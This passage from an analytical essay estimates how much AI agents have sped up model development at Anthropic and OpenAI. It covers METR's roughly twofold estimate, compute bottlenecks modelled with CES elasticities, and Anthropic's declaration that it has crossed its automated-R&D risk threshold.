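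Kwa's formula gives a much less certain answer for the newer 45-fold figure. Researchers' output would have risen 6.7-fold with an elasticity of 1 and 3.7-fold with an elasticity of 0.5, but the lower elasticity would require coding to be about 550 times as fast per hour, which is hard to believe. Much of the extra code is probably longer or less useful than what people wrote by hand. The 45-fold figure also isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, since one covers contributors and uses a 2021–2024 baseline, while the other covers engineers and uses a 2024 baseline.

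### How fast the models improved

The better test is whether the models are improving faster. Until recently, the evidence suggested that agents had changed the pace only moderately. In April 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

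In November, METR published a higher estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

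The result depends heavily on how METR analyzed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure are that Anthropic understated its earlier progress and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The acceleration is clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a jump with Claude Mythos.

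Benchmarks also mostly cover well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade. METR cautions that progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated as much, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

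Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic crosses it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July already met the company's early warning threshold.

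On November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, it had concluded in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met it, though with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the declaration is a forecast for the company and the system card assesses a single model. The declaration is therefore weak evidence that a doubling has already happened.

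### What a doubling would imply about compute

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. More compute for experiments could explain part of the rest, since Anthropic's spending on R&D compute and internal use rose 4.9-fold in the year to the first half of 2026.

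The table shows the CES function's output for different amounts of AI labor, again with equal weights for compute and labor and no penalty for parallel work.

| Increase in research labor from AI | Research effort at σ = 0.5 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (Kwa) | 1.4x | 1.6x | 1.7x |
| 6.7x (one agent as one employee) | 1.7x | 2.6x | 3.4x |
| 12x (employees' estimates) | 1.8x | 3.5x | 5.3x |

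A 1.7-fold speed-up could mean that agents add a great deal of labor that goes largely to waste because compute is short, or that they add a modest amount that the lab can put to good use. Without a reliable measure of how much labor agents provide, the speed-up isn't enough to determine σ.

It may still rule out some low values of σ. Models used to improve partly because training runs grew, and that growth did not speed up, so better algorithms and data must account for the acceleration. If they were responsible for half of earlier progress, they would have had to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4). That is above the twofold ceiling at σ = 0.5, so METR's central estimate counts against a bottleneck that severe. The low end of its uncertainty range does not, because if total progress was only 1.3 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase,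 algorithms and data would have had to improve about 1.5 times as fast, which is below the ceiling.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. At σ = 0.5, the acceleration would soon reach the ceiling set by compute for experiments unless that compute grew too.

### Why progress rose less than labor

If agents multiplied Anthropic's research labor by 7 or 12, a doubling of progress is modest by comparison. A shortage of compute for experiments is one possible reason. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began tracking experiments in January 2025. Its compute also grew a lot in that time, so agents, added compute or both could explain the increase.

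A security measure at OpenAI provides more direct evidence of the demand for compute. On August 7, the company restricted where its researchers could run a new model, Astra. In the following week, reinforcement-learning work on models of that class used 59% less GPU capacity, but work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, but they might have run them even if they expected to learn little, because using chips that a lab has already paid for costs almost nothing extra.

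METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so outsiders can't tell how much weight this finding deserves.

Another possibility is that agents mostly speed up work that was never scarce. The Decoder reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June. Agents at OpenAI seem to be very good at solving technical problems, since researchers there post fewer requests for technical help and one team has stopped holding support sessions. That saves time, but people still have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. Records of how researchers spend their time would help to test this possibility. In Kwa's model, if the amount of code rises eightfold, researchers still spend half their time coding if the elasticity of substitution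 between coding and other work is 1, but only 17% if it is 0.5. More chips should also help a team less if judgment is scarce than if compute is.

The agents may also be weaker than their numbers suggest. The frequent interventions at OpenAI are evidence of this, as is the gap between employees' estimates of 12x and Kwa's 2.5x. The 12x comes from interviews and informal polls, and self-reports can be wrong. In METR's earlier trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Better measures would be the success rate of agents working entirely alone and the share of their ideas that ends up in a final training run. If weak agents are the main problem, better models should speed up progress even on the same chips.

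Finally, the effects may not have appeared yet. Anthropic's internal use of Claude doubled about every month from January to September, if it grew steadily. September would then account for half of all use in those nine months, and August and September together for three-quarters. A model that finished training in early autumn could have benefited from only a small part of that work. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic gets its data on the pace of progress with a delay and may recognize an acceleration only after it has happened. Lags almost certainly explain part of the gap. If agent use levels off, it will become clearer how much they explain, because the delayed effects should keep speeding up progress for some months afterward. If compute is the constraint instead, progress should level off even while agent use keeps growing.

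Spending data could help as well. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that labs track capital's share of R&D spending and how researchers use their time. Labs would also have to separate compute for agents from compute for experiments. Anthropic seems able to do this already, since it reported separate shares for one week in July, when safety work took about 6% of all its R&D compute but about 12% of the compute for R&D done by AI.

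The speed-up now fits both accounts, but another large increase in agents would distinguish between them. If Anthropic went from 30,000 agents to 300,000 with the same staff and the same compute for experiments, and each agent again counted as one employee, research effort would rise by 13% at σ = 0.5 and almost threefold at σ = 1. METR could detect a difference that large even with its rough methods, once new models had time to benefit from the agents' work.
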